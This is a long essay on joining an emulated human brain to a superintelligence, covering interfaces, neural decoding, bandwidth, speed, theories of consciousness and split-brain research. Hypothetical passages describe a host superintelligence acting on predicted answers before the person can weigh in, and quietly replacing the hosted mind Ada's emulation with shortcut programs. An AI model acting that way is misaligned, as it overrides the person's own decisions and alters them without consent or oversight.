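Suppose the emulation works, has a simulated body, and passes whatever tests its makers have agreed on. Joining it to a superintelligence would then need no surgery. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) point out that if one computer runs two emulated brains, connecting a neuron in one to a neuron in the other is much like adding a connection within a single brain. They regard this as a fairly straightforward problem in computer science.

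They are right that the wiring would be easy, since a programmer could add a million connections in an afternoon. But the result might be noise, or something like a seizure, because neither the human mind nor the superintelligence could interpret the other's signals. How much this matters depends on how closely the two are meant to be joined.

### Five degrees of connection

| Degree | What engineers would have to build | What passes between the two sides | Is it reversible? |
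|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hardware | Software that keeps two programs apart on one machine | Nothing, though both draw on the same processors and storage | Yes, by moving the emulation to another computer |
| Messages through simulated senses | A screen, a voice or a virtual visitor in the emulation's simulated world | Words, pictures and gestures | Yes, at any moment; the person remembers the conversation |
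| Direct reading and writing of neurons | A translator between neural activity and the AI's internal signals | Perceptions, intentions and feelings, as patterns of activity | Engineers can cut the link, but the brain model will have adapted to it |
| Shared memory | A common store, and a way for the brain model to file things there and find them again | Memories and knowledge | Only if the person keeps a complete copy |
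| Shared decision-making | A process in which both sides' preferences compete to produce one choice | Goals, plans and objections | Early on, perhaps; not once each side depends on the other |

Data centres already share hardware in this way. One machine runs many customers' programs and keeps them out of each other's memory, and the same arrangement is enough to host a mind.

Messages are also fairly easy, because the emulation already has simulated eyes and ears and both sides know a human language. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, observes that two minds may struggle to communicate if they share no protocol, culture or environment. A person and an AI trained on human writing share a good deal of all three. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has already let a living man who cannot speak use his implant to send commands in words to Grok, an AI agent that then carries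 out tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company has tried the feature with only one participant and has published no figures for its accuracy or reliability.

Neurons are much easier to access in an emulation than in a living brain, because the program already holds the state of every simulated cell. Reading a cell means looking up a number, and writing to it means changing that number. The link is harder to undo, because after a month of use the brain model's synapses will have changed in response to the AI's signals, and cutting the connection won't change them back. Engineers could restore a backup from before the link, but the person would lose their memories of that month.

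Shared memory can work in two ways. The system could copy each item into the brain model whenever the person recalls it, so they would still have it after disconnecting. Or it could keep a single version in the host, as with Ada's memory of her mother's kitchen, and leave only a pointer in the brain model. That saves space and keeps everyone's information up to date, but the person can't retrieve the item after disconnecting. A storage setting decides between the two, and the person might never see it.

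In the weak form of shared decision-making, the superintelligence proposes an action and the person accepts or refuses it, which only requires exchanging messages. In the strong form, the superintelligence's signals feed directly into the brain model's process for choosing actions, so the person may have no separate moment to consider a proposal and agree to it.

### The translation problem

A language model represents the idea of a lemon as a long list of numbers, which changes with the surrounding text. In a brain, thinking of a lemon involves activity in many neurons, some concerned with yellow, some with sourness, and some perhaps with memories of a relative who cooked with lemons. Neither the numbers nor the neural activity is labeled with what it represents.

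A translator made for one brain wouldn't work on another. Human brains, unlike worms', don't match up cell by cell, and people have different memories. Even within one brain, the apparent meaning of a neuron's signal can change. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain* argues that when researchers say a neuron "encodes" something, the code depends on details of the experiment that the signal doesn't carry. A cell that seems to mean "yellow" while someone looks at fruit might be doing something else when they dream.

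Engineers get round this by collecting examples and training software to find the mapping. The best results so far come from implants that turn brain activity into text. In one trial, two people with paralysis tried to move their fingers as if typing. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, an AI model identified the keys they were aiming for from activity in the brain's movement area. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the system needed as few as 30 sentences of calibration. The faster participant reached 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong.

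Decoding attempted speech is faster. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that one participant had reached 75 words per minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and a 5.8% error rate, or about four wrong words a minute. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) compares this with a BrainGate implant that in 2024 reached about 32 words per minute, with 90.2% accuracy on its second day with a vocabulary of the same size. The comparison is rough because the two systems had different users and Neuralink's result is preliminary and comes from the company. Still, people can clearly learn to use these mappings, and they work well enough for conversation.

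These speech decoders map attempted movements to words, however. English speakers make broadly similar movements to say "lemon", and the software is set up to look for English. A language model also tidies the Brown system's output, so some of the accuracy comes from predicting which words usually follow which. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) stresses that the user must deliberately try to speak or move, and that the implant doesn't pick up spontaneous thoughts or memories. Researchers decoded inner speech in real time in 2025, but with unstable accuracy.

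In work that comes closer to meaning, neuroscientists play someone a story, feed the same story to a language model, and fit a formula that predicts the person's brain activity from the model's internal numbers. Such formulas work to some extent, which suggests that brains and language models organise language in partly similar ways. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, mentions systems that can reconstruct the content of language a person has heard or imagined. But a brain scan averages over huge numbers of cells, and predicting part of that average is much easier than building a translator that could pass one particular memory of a lemon to an AI and get it back unchanged.

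Jiang also raises the problem of deciding which of a person's brain states count as messages, which becomes harder as recording improves. People prepare words they never say, start actions they then cancel, and have feelings they would rather keep private. An implant with a few hundred electrodes misses most of this activity, but a superintelligence with access to every simulated neuron would have all of it available. Jiang's answer is that the person must select and confirm a state before it counts as theirs. That would protect the person, but it would also limit the link to the speed at which they can confirm states.

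Writing to a brain is harder than reading from it. Cochlear implants send a crude signal, generally from 16 to 22 electrodes, but many users can follow everyday speech without lip-reading. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that after decades of work on retinal implants, all the patients who received them were still legally blind. Transferring skills would be harder still. Jiang points out that one pianist's pattern of brain activity would be useful to another only if it fitted the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes. Uploads could share a standard pair of simulated hands, but their brains would still differ.

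An emulation would make the search for a mapping much easier. Engineers could record every neuron at once and show the brain model a lemon ten thousand times from exactly the same saved state, which nobody can do with a living person. The emulated person might object to this. *Feasible Mind Uploading* (2014) notes that a brain–machine interface always requires the machine or the brain to adapt, and that an emulation's functions are easy to modify. For an upload, most of the adapting could happen on the machine's side.

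### Growing a second cortex

Sotala and Valpola propose an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They suggest that the brain and the exocortex should learn each other's signals by working together, as the parts of a brain do.

Each area of the cortex receives its own main input, along with signals from neighbouring areas. If the main input is ambiguous, signals from the neighbours can decide how it is interpreted. A blurred yellow shape might be a lemon or a tennis ball, but a smell of cooking favours the lemon. The winning interpretation then strengthens matching interpretations elsewhere, until most of the cortex is processing the same object. Neuroscientists call this biased competition, and Sotala and Valpola think it explains how attention becomes unified. An exocortex would take part if it followed the same rules and had enough connections with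 the cortex for each to change the other's interpretation.

At first, neither the brain nor the exocortex could interpret the other's signals. Each would have to learn from experience which of its own inputs those signals tended to predict. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years, like learning a skill or recovering from a brain injury. After that, brain functions could start to move to the exocortex. The brain already forms new long-term memories in the hippocampus and gradually consolidates them in the cortex without the person noticing. As the living brain aged and failed, the exocortex could take over its work in a similar way, until the person existed only in the exocortex. Two people whose exocortices used a standard interface could also link up quickly, much as strangers who share a language can talk at once.

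The evidence for this proposal concerns the brain's ability to adapt. People who use a device that turns camera images into tingling on the tongue eventually experience the tingling as something like sight. Rats with electrodes in two areas of the cortex have learned to adjust the output of one area according to feedback the experimenters sent to the other. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) relays the company's account that its users first move a cursor by trying to move a hand, but within minutes stop thinking about the hand and simply move the cursor.

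This evidence shows that brains can learn to use a device, but not that a device can take over a memory or a decision, and nobody has built an exocortex. The proposal also assumes that most of the cortex runs variations of one general procedure, which Sotala and Valpola acknowledge is disputed. Adult brains are also less flexible than young ones. An adult who loses the area that handles colour can lose colour vision permanently, while a small child with the same damage would probably recover.

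For the mechanism to work in an emulation, the emulated synapses would need to change with experience as real ones do. A model that copied only the wiring and the strength of each connection would run, but it couldn't grow together with anything. This requirement is hard to meet because nobody yet knows how to infer a brain's learning rules from preserved tissue. If engineers met it, the learning should carry over, because it depends on how neurons respond to signals, not on their being alive.

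Some steps would be easier in software than with electrodes. Sotala and Valpola estimate that merging minds would take at least millions of connections, based on the 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that join the brain's two halves. Implanting that many electrodes would be daunting, but storing that many connections in software would take only a modest amount of memory.

The gradual takeover is less likely with an emulation. In the original proposal, functions move because the living brain is failing, but an emulation doesn't age. Its simulated cortex could keep working beside the exocortex indefinitely, and the person might remain a linked mind. Functions would move only if the exocortex did the job so much better that the old circuits fell out of use, or if someone shut those circuits down on purpose. An upload would therefore have more say than a dying patient over how far the process went,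 if whoever ran the hardware allowed it. Engineers could also check how far it had gone by disconnecting a copy of the emulation from the exocortex and seeing what the copy could no longer do.

There is also a gap between an exocortex, which learns by the cortex's rules, and a superintelligence, which may work quite differently. The exocortex would then be an adapter, with brain-like connections on one side and the superintelligence on the other. Engineers would still have to translate between the exocortex and the superintelligence, but they would be free to redesign both.

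### How much information would have to flow?

Musk said he founded Neuralink because fingers are too slow to keep up with AI, though how slow they are depends on what one counts.

Zheng and Meister count choices. They ask how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignore variations that make no difference to the task, and express the result in bits. (One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters per word, and with each character of English worth only about 1 bit because the language is so predictable, this comes to

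2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

How hard the typist presses the keys doesn't count. Surprisingly many activities have a similar rate. A top player of the video game *StarCraft* also manages about 10 bits per second. A champion who studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded had taken in about 12 bits per second.

The same conversion works for implants that produce English text, so their results can be roughly compared with typing. Most other published figures measure something else.

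| Activity or link | Bits per second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fast typing, 120 words per minute | 10 | Choices of text, at 1 bit per character |
| Clear narration, 160 words per minute | 13 | As for typing |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Speech by another method, which gives a higher figure |
| Brown typing implant (2026), 22 words per minute | about 2 | As for typing, before errors |
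| Neuralink speech implant (2026), 75 words per minute | about 6 | As for typing, before errors; a company result |
| Neuralink cursor control (2026) | over 10 | Choices of targets on a screen; a company result |
| EEG, read through the scalp (2025) | up to 61 | A theoretical rate that leaves out the time spent moving the eyes |
| Paradromics implant | over 200 | Information the device collected; a company benchmark |
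| Fibres between the brain's halves | 2 to 2.5 billion | An estimate from the number of fibres |

Only the typing, narration and text-implant rows use the same measure. Even the two figures for speech differ threefold, largely because researchers can make different allowances for how predictable language is. Cursor tests vary too. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives Neuralink's figure for able-bodied people with a mouse as 8 to 10 bits per second, but *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports only 4.8 to 6.4 for ordinary mouse users. The tests evidently differ, so a participant whose implant exceeds 10 bits per second hasn't necessarily outperformed a mouse unless both were measured on the same test.

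The EEG figure of 61 bits per second comes from *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025). In that system, the user looks at one of many visual targets, and the computer identifies the target from the brain's response. Nobody could keep up that rate in use, because looking from one target to the next takes time. The figure in Paradromics' *Clinical Study* is the capacity of a device, with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and is a poor guide to how fast anyone could express a thought through it.

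The estimate for the fibres between the brain's halves comes from multiplying Sotala and Valpola's 200 to 250 million fibres by Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second for a typical neuron in the cortex. It is probably too high, since many of the fibres must carry overlapping information. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) lists the Paradromics implant as having 421 electrodes and "gigabit-class" raw data. That rate isn't comparable to the estimate for the brain's own connection, because raw data is mostly finely sampled voltage, much of it useless for working out what the neurons are doing. The survey also lists a 32-channel implant that both records and stimulates, as a two-way link would have to.

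Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk has misunderstood the problem. People feel that their inner life is far richer than anything they can say, but Zheng and Meister think this is an illusion that comes from being able to think any one of many things next. They predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second and might as well use a telephone. In the *New York Times* (Zimmer, 2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious signals that control the body. Jiang accepts that the measurements may miss a faster stream of inner plans or meanings, and says that its size is still an open question.

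Zheng and Meister make the stronger case about messages. If people can only decide what to say at about 10 bits per second, a conversation with a superintelligence through simulated senses already runs close to that limit, and direct access to neurons would make it only a little faster. Their argument is weaker against shared memory. Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist joined to a physicist. An idea in physics might solve a problem in economics, but the economist doesn't know enough to ask about it, and the physicist doesn't know that it would help. Either could notice the connection if the same train of thought could draw on both fields. Measurements of what people type or say would never capture this exchange, and the fibres between the brain's halves are a better guide to how much of it there might be.

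An emulation could easily transmit either amount. Two billion bits per second is about eight times the download speed that Zimmer gives for a typical American home, and computers in a data centre exchange data far faster. Bandwidth severely limits living people with implants, but the difficulties for an upload would be translation and how fast the person can think.

### The difference in speed

Nobody knows how fast a superintelligence would think, but machines can already act much faster than people. Researchers who pit programs against human *StarCraft* players have to slow the programs down to make the contest fair. Suppose a superintelligence works 1,000 times as fast as a human and hosts an emulation that runs at human speed. If it asks the emulated person a question and they take two seconds to say yes, it can do more than half an hour of human work while it waits.

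When the two exchange messages, the delay is only an inconvenience, because the superintelligence can do something else while it waits. A direct link to neurons is more demanding, because signals have to arrive at the right moment to influence the brain's internal competition. Jiang points out that the main rhythms of mammals' brains have stayed much the same while brain volume has grown several thousandfold, which suggests that their timing is hard to change. So any part of the superintelligence that exchanges signals with the simulated neurons would have to match the emulation's timing, even if the rest ran much faster.

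If every shared decision has to wait for the person, the superintelligence loses most of its advantage in speed. It could avoid the wait by predicting the person's answer, acting on it and checking afterwards. As its predictions improved, it would have less reason to check. The person would still formally share in the decision, but the action might be over before they had formed an opinion.

The obvious remedy is to speed up the emulation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We have to Upgrade* argues that human thinking speed is a tighter limit than communication bandwidth, and that emulations, unlike brains, can run faster with more hardware. Chalmers (2014) writes in *Mind Uploading* that people who want to match the speed of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core altogether.

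The chips needed to store an emulated brain might also run it somewhat faster than a biological one. On the earlier estimates for the simplest kind of emulation, 500 chips could do the arithmetic for one brain at normal speed, but storing the model in memory would take 4,500 to 9,000. Those chips could do the arithmetic at 9 to 18 times normal speed if data moved between them quickly enough. Running at 1,000 times normal speed would take 500,000 chips and about 500 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station.

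At much higher speeds, distance becomes a problem. Signals between far-apart regions of a brain take several milliseconds to arrive. At a million times normal speed, the computer would have to deliver them in several billionths of a second, during which light travels only a metre or two. The whole emulation and its share of the cooling would have to fit into a space about the size of a wardrobe.

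If every process in the brain model sped up equally, the person would feel no different. The simulated world would have to speed up too, or it would seem to freeze. At 1,000 times normal speed, an upload would live through a thousand years in one calendar year. A ten-second question from a sister outside would seem to the upload to last nearly three hours. An upload that wanted to stay close to its family might prefer to run slowly much of the time and speed up only for work with the superintelligence.

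A faster clock would also leave the person's way of thinking unchanged. At 1,000 times normal speed they might produce 10,000 bits per second by the sister's watch, but still only 10 per second they experienced. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, and a sped-up emulation of one would too. Sotala and Valpola think an exocortex could support several trains of thought at once by keeping their activity separate while letting them share the same synapses. That would mean redesigning the brain model, and it is unclear whether the result would still be a single mind.

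## Would the fused being be conscious?

A being is conscious, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that being. A bat is probably conscious in this sense, and a stone is not. An upload might remember its mother's kitchen, miss it and talk about it at length without experiencing anything. Giving up a living brain to become such an upload would be a mistake, even if the upload sounded happy.

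For a hosted mind, the question is whether a running emulation of a brain has experiences. Fusion makes the question harder, because the being would do some of its remembering and planning in software that isn't modelled on a brain.

### The case for a conscious upload

Most people who expect uploads to be conscious are functionalists. They think a mind depends on what its parts do, including its internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Many add that the relevant workings are a computation, so running the right program would be enough. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that this addition combines several claims. It requires that a computer could in principle calculate what the brain does, that hardware people could actually build could do the calculation, and that the calculation would preserve whatever organisation the mind depends on. The last of these raises most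 of the philosophical problems.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences. By organisation he means a set of components, which need not be neurons, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside input. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised like a brain, John Searle imagined water pipes, and both found it absurd that experience would result. Chalmers answers that a hundred billion neurons don't look like a promising source of experience either.

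To get past this clash of intuitions, he uses the gradual replacement of a brain's neurons by silicon chips. His argument starts from the opposite of what he believes and tries to show that it leads somewhere implausible:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a person's brain, with the same fine-grained organisation, has no experience.
2. A series of small replacements could turn the person into that duplicate without ever changing the organisation.
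3. Along the way, experience would either vanish at a single step or gradually fade.
4. It would not vanish at a single step, because swapping one neuron, or a few molecules, would then switch off a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it faded, someone partway through would be conscious, rational and free of any malfunction, yet badly wrong about their own experience.
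6. Conscious, rational beings with no malfunction are not that badly wrong about their own experience.
7. So the duplicate has experience after all.

Chalmers imagines Joe, a man partway through having his neurons replaced with silicon chips, at a basketball game. Joe sees faded pink where he used to see bright red, and he hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. But he still raves about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, because his brain's organisation controls what he says and hasn't changed. If noticing is something a brain does, he doesn't notice anything wrong in private either. A person falling asleep also loses vividness, but they become less alert too, whereas Joe is wide awake and can tell a dozen shades of red apart.

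### How critics resist the argument

Premise 2 fails if only a neuron can do a neuron's job. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, cites the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao for the possibility that no silicon duplicate could exist. Chalmers replies that his principle would still be true, since it only concerns what happens if there is a duplicate. But if no duplicate could exist, the upload would lack the organisation that was supposed to guarantee its experience.

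Mogensen himself disputes premise 3. Suppose that admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace the metal with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze, though it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. If experience is a pattern of brain activity, there might likewise be no fact about whether Joe still has a brain, and so no fact about whether he still has his original, vivid experience, though at no point does he have a faint pink one.

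Mogensen's argument only works if experience must be either wholly present or wholly absent. Imagine that the surgeon replaces only the neurons involved in vision. Someone who thinks experience requires neurons might naturally conclude that Joe now has no visual experience but can still hear the crowd. Joe would then be badly wrong about what he sees, and Chalmers's argument would apply again. Mogensen has to deny that Joe could be in this state, so he relies on the disputed view that the parts of an experience exist only because the whole does.

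Other critics accept that experience could disappear all at once, and reject premise 4. Mogensen discusses a 2024 paper by Sebastián and Martínez, who point to equations in which a tiny change tips a system from one stable state towards another. He objects that they give no reason to think experience follows such an equation. He compares experience to a sentence about bright yellow socks, written in ever fainter pencil. The socks it describes stay just as bright until the sentence is gone. Perhaps experience could also fade without seeming any dimmer to the person who has it.

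Searle rejects premise 5. He imagines a patient who knows he is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers argues that nothing in this patient's brain could be the new thought "I can't see", because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported thoughts about basketball. Block makes a better objection to the same premise. He says Joe obviously does have a malfunction, since the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are getting everything wrong. To call Joe healthy because his organisation is normal assumes that only organisation matters, which is the point in dispute.

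Premise 6 is probably the weakest. It generalises from ordinary people to someone whose brain has been half replaced by chips, and it has exceptions even among ordinary people. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is damaged and Joe's is not, but that reply faces Block's objection again. Anyone who distrusts the finished duplicate's reports also has no obvious reason to trust Joe's. The argument shows that denying the duplicate's consciousness has consequences that are hard to accept, but several philosophers accept them.

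### The hardware objection

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is the most specific rival. Tononi starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as being a unified whole, and infers what a physical system would need to have them. According to the theory, the system's parts must affect one another so thoroughly that the whole does more than the parts would separately. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this.

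Neurons affect one another directly, often in loops. In a conventional computer, a simulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory, which the processor updates by following a program. The physical connections between the computer's transistors stay the same whatever it simulates. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that computers running faithful simulations of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) stresses that this conclusion doesn't depend on the program, so better software would not change it.

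In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the theory's supporters illustrate the point with three networks, each with three on–off units, that respond to inputs identically and even pass through equivalent sequences of internal states. Because the units are connected differently in each network, the theory assigns the networks different causal structures and therefore different experiences, if any. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that a system without any feedback could in principle perform any computation, even though its Φ would be zero.

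The theory could allow the patient to remain conscious if each silicon chip sat where a neuron had been and acted on its neighbours in the same way. But in some versions of gradual uploading, the chips' work later moves to an ordinary computer. Under the theory, the patient's experience would then dwindle or disappear while the patient went on describing it, so a supporter of the theory must reject premise 4 or premise 6. A customer who believed the theory would need both the machine and the host to have brain-like physical connections.

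The theory's conclusion about computers is only as reliable as its starting assumptions, and no experiment on a computer can test it. Tononi and Koch also accept that some very simple systems may have a little consciousness, which many people find harder to believe than a conscious upload.

### Does experience need a living body?

Searle thought that consciousness comes from the biological powers of brains, and that running a program can't supply them. A simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet, so he saw no reason to expect a simulated brain to feel anything. Chalmers replies in *Mind Uploading* that although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend only on organisation and carry over into a simulation, and the storm comparison can't show whether consciousness is one of them. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism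 and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation should therefore identify what it is missing.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He notes that a computation in Alan Turing's sense is an ordered series of steps, and the time between them makes no difference. In a brain, exact timing may matter, as may continuous electromagnetic fields and chemicals that drift between cells. A digital computer can generally only approximate such processes. Other biological functions, such as metabolism, need particular materials. The interview page *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* adds that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete brain simulation would have to simulate metabolism too.

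*Is the mind a program?* raises the same doubt from an engineering perspective. Computers keep software separate from hardware, so a program can move to a new machine. If brains have no such separation, there may be no program to extract, and only a far more detailed physical simulation could reproduce the mind.

Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things, and he doesn't insist that they be carbon-based. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to life. Electromagnetic fields certainly aren't. Seth gives good reasons to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, but nobody has shown that experience depends on any of these properties. If it does depend on metabolism, an upload is unlikely to be conscious, because a simulated metabolism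 doesn't keep anything alive.

### When the host installs a faster program

Ada, the upload fused with a superintelligence, faces a further risk because her emulation is slow and takes a lot of computing power. Suppose the superintelligence works out what signals her emulated visual cortex sends to the rest of her brain, then replaces it with a much shorter program that sends exactly the same signals. It does the same for her moods and judgement until no emulated neurons are left, and her sister can't tell the difference.

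Functionalists disagree about whether Ada's experience would survive because they disagree about how much a system's internal structure matters. Kanai and Ma once proposed identifying a system's states only by how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. By that standard, the short program is in the same states as the emulation, and so is a table that lists a response to every possible input history. (Nobody could build the table. At ten bits of input per second, one minute allows 2^600 histories, or about 10^180, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms.) Kanai and Ma now think this standard leaves out something that probably matters. They also want the internal parts to correspond, so that interfering with a part of one system has the matching effect inside the other. The short program would fail this test wherever it skipped one of the emulation's steps.

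It is unclear how closely the internal workings must match. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of bubble sort and merge sort, which put a list into the same order by different steps. A functionalist can consistently say that experience requires one procedure and not the other, but there is no agreed test for whether two physical processes follow the same procedure. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), the formal description doesn't determine the right level of detail, because many levels fit it. Chalmers requires the organisation to be detailed enough to determine how the person would behave in any situation. He thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient and that a coarser one might be, so some simplification may be possible.

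His argument about Joe may support more than he would like, including the claim that experience survives shortcuts. Suppose the host has replaced only Ada's visual cortex with shortcuts. The parts of her that form judgements receive the same signals as before, so she still judges that the lemon in front of her is bright yellow. If the missing steps had dimmed her experience, she would be badly wrong about it even though her judgement was working perfectly. A functionalist who used premise 6 to argue that experience survives replacing neurons with chips has to explain why the premise doesn't also show that it survives replacing chips with shortcuts. The argument is easier to resist once shortcuts have replaced her judgement too, because there may then be no one left who could be mistaken.

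Fusion also raises a problem that a separate emulation would avoid. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, argues that a computer might have the right organisation for consciousness but implement it in the wrong way, and that the parts playing each role need a certain integrity. Because Ada shares memories and a visual cortex with her host, it is doubtful whether these count as parts of her in the required sense.

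Asking Ada wouldn't settle any of this, because the new program gives the same outputs as the emulation, including "Yes, I'm still here, and the lemon is yellow" and any doubts the emulation would have expressed. Shiller warns that behaviour can mislead us about systems built to mimic us, and this one mimics Ada perfectly. The superintelligence could inspect every step of both programs, which nobody can do with a living brain, but it would still need a correct theory of consciousness to know which steps mattered.

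### What the experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to count only minds that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human.

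| Statement about digital minds | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| They are possible in principle | 90% | 86.4% |
| Someone will create one eventually | 73% | 70.7% |
| One exists by 2025 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| One exists by 2030 | 20% | 25.5% |
| One exists by 2040 | 40% | 39.8% |
| One exists by 2050 | 50% | 48.8% |
| One exists by 2100 | 65% | 62.6% |

The standard deviation was 16 percentage points for possibility in principle and 21 points for eventual creation. Only eight of the 66 respondents to the question about creation gave a probability below 50%. The groups differed more on dates. For 2040, the median was 15% among the forecasters, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and about 50% among both the AI specialists and the researchers on digital minds.

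A different 2025 paper, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, is easy to confuse with this one. Caviola and Saad describe it as a survey of a larger and more representative sample of AI researchers, along with members of the American public. The median respondent in both groups named 2050 as the year by which conscious AI had a 50% chance of existing, the same figure as in the table.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already took digital minds seriously. Some respondents also gave the gradual replacement argument as a reason for their answers, so the 90% partly measures how persuasive that argument is. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, which is encouraging for a hosted mind but less so for Ada after her host has rewritten her.

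### What evidence would help?

Chalmers describes an experiment that surgeons might one day perform on a living person. They would install a silicon circuit that does the same job as a small part of the brain, with a switch to transfer the work from one to the other. The person would look at a red apple and report what they saw as the switch was flipped back and forth. Chalmers expects the person to report seeing the same red throughout. He says that report would make him even more confident that experience depends on organisation, though it wouldn't be proof.

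If the circuit does the same job, the person's report of their experience has to stay the same whether or not the experience does. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in a person failing to notice a real change in such a case. A neutral reader choosing between Chalmers and integrated information theory should therefore learn very little from the report, since both predict it. Chalmers is probably right that most people would stop doubting once their friends had silicon parts and seemed normal, but they would do so even if the doubts were correct.

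The experiment would be much more informative about whether a silicon duplicate is possible. If ordinary chips worked in one area after another, and patients lived with them for years without complaint, Premise 2 would be hard to deny, and Seth's worries about timing and chemistry would lose some force. If patients instead complained that colours had gone grey until engineers reproduced the tissue's electric fields, those fields would look important. Complaints would be the most useful result, because engineers could then find out which missing feature restored the colour.

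Researchers would need evidence from living brains to choose between the theories, because people's reports are easier to trust. They could use each theory to predict which sleepers are dreaming, then wake them and ask. A theory that consistently predicted better than the others would deserve some credence about machines, though a computer is very different from a sleeping person. Ada's case would depend entirely on such a theory, because a circuit that copied every neuron and one that took shortcuts would, if both were well made, produce exactly the same report about the apple.

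## Would there be one mind or several?

Suppose Ada is a hosted mind before her fusion, and that she and the superintelligence are both conscious. They run on the same machine but exchange no information. An engineer then adds connections between them, one at a time, until each can access all of the other's perceptions, memories and decisions. There are two subjects of experience at the start and plausibly one at the end. It is hard to say when the number changed, or whether it changed at any particular moment.

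*When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) defines a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together. If Ada tastes a lemon while she hears rain, there is something it is like to have both experiences at once, so they belong to one bundle. If Ada tastes the lemon and the superintelligence hears the rain, but nobody has both experiences, there are two bundles. A subject in this sense may not be the same as a person. Two subjects in one body might cooperate so well that everyone treats them as one person, and one subject might have several personalities.

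### Cutting the connection

Nobody has joined two adult brains, but surgeons have partly divided single brains. They sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the brain's two halves, to control severe epilepsy.

In the 1960s Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing these "split-brain" patients at Caltech. Each half of the brain mainly handles the opposite side of the body and of the visual field, and the left half usually controls speech. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that a patient with closed eyes can name a comb held in the right hand. When the comb is in the left hand, the patient can't say what it is, but will run it through their hair when asked to use it.

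A split-brain patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't explain why. In 1982 MacKay and MacKay showed him a digit on the same side and got him to play a guessing game with himself. He guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down, until he said the right number. Two people seemed to be playing, but perhaps there was only one, who knew the number, had trouble saying it, and used the pointing as a prompt. Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave much like anyone else and report feeling unchanged by the operation.

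Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged the textbook account in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare something on their left with something on their right. But they could tell when an object appeared anywhere in their visual field, and they did far better than chance at reporting where and what it was. They did equally well whether they answered aloud, with their left hand or with their right hand. The team concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious agent.

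Critics replied that two agents could produce the same results. The operation spares connections deeper in the brain, and each half has some control over both arms. One half might also cue the other with tiny movements of the eyes or face.

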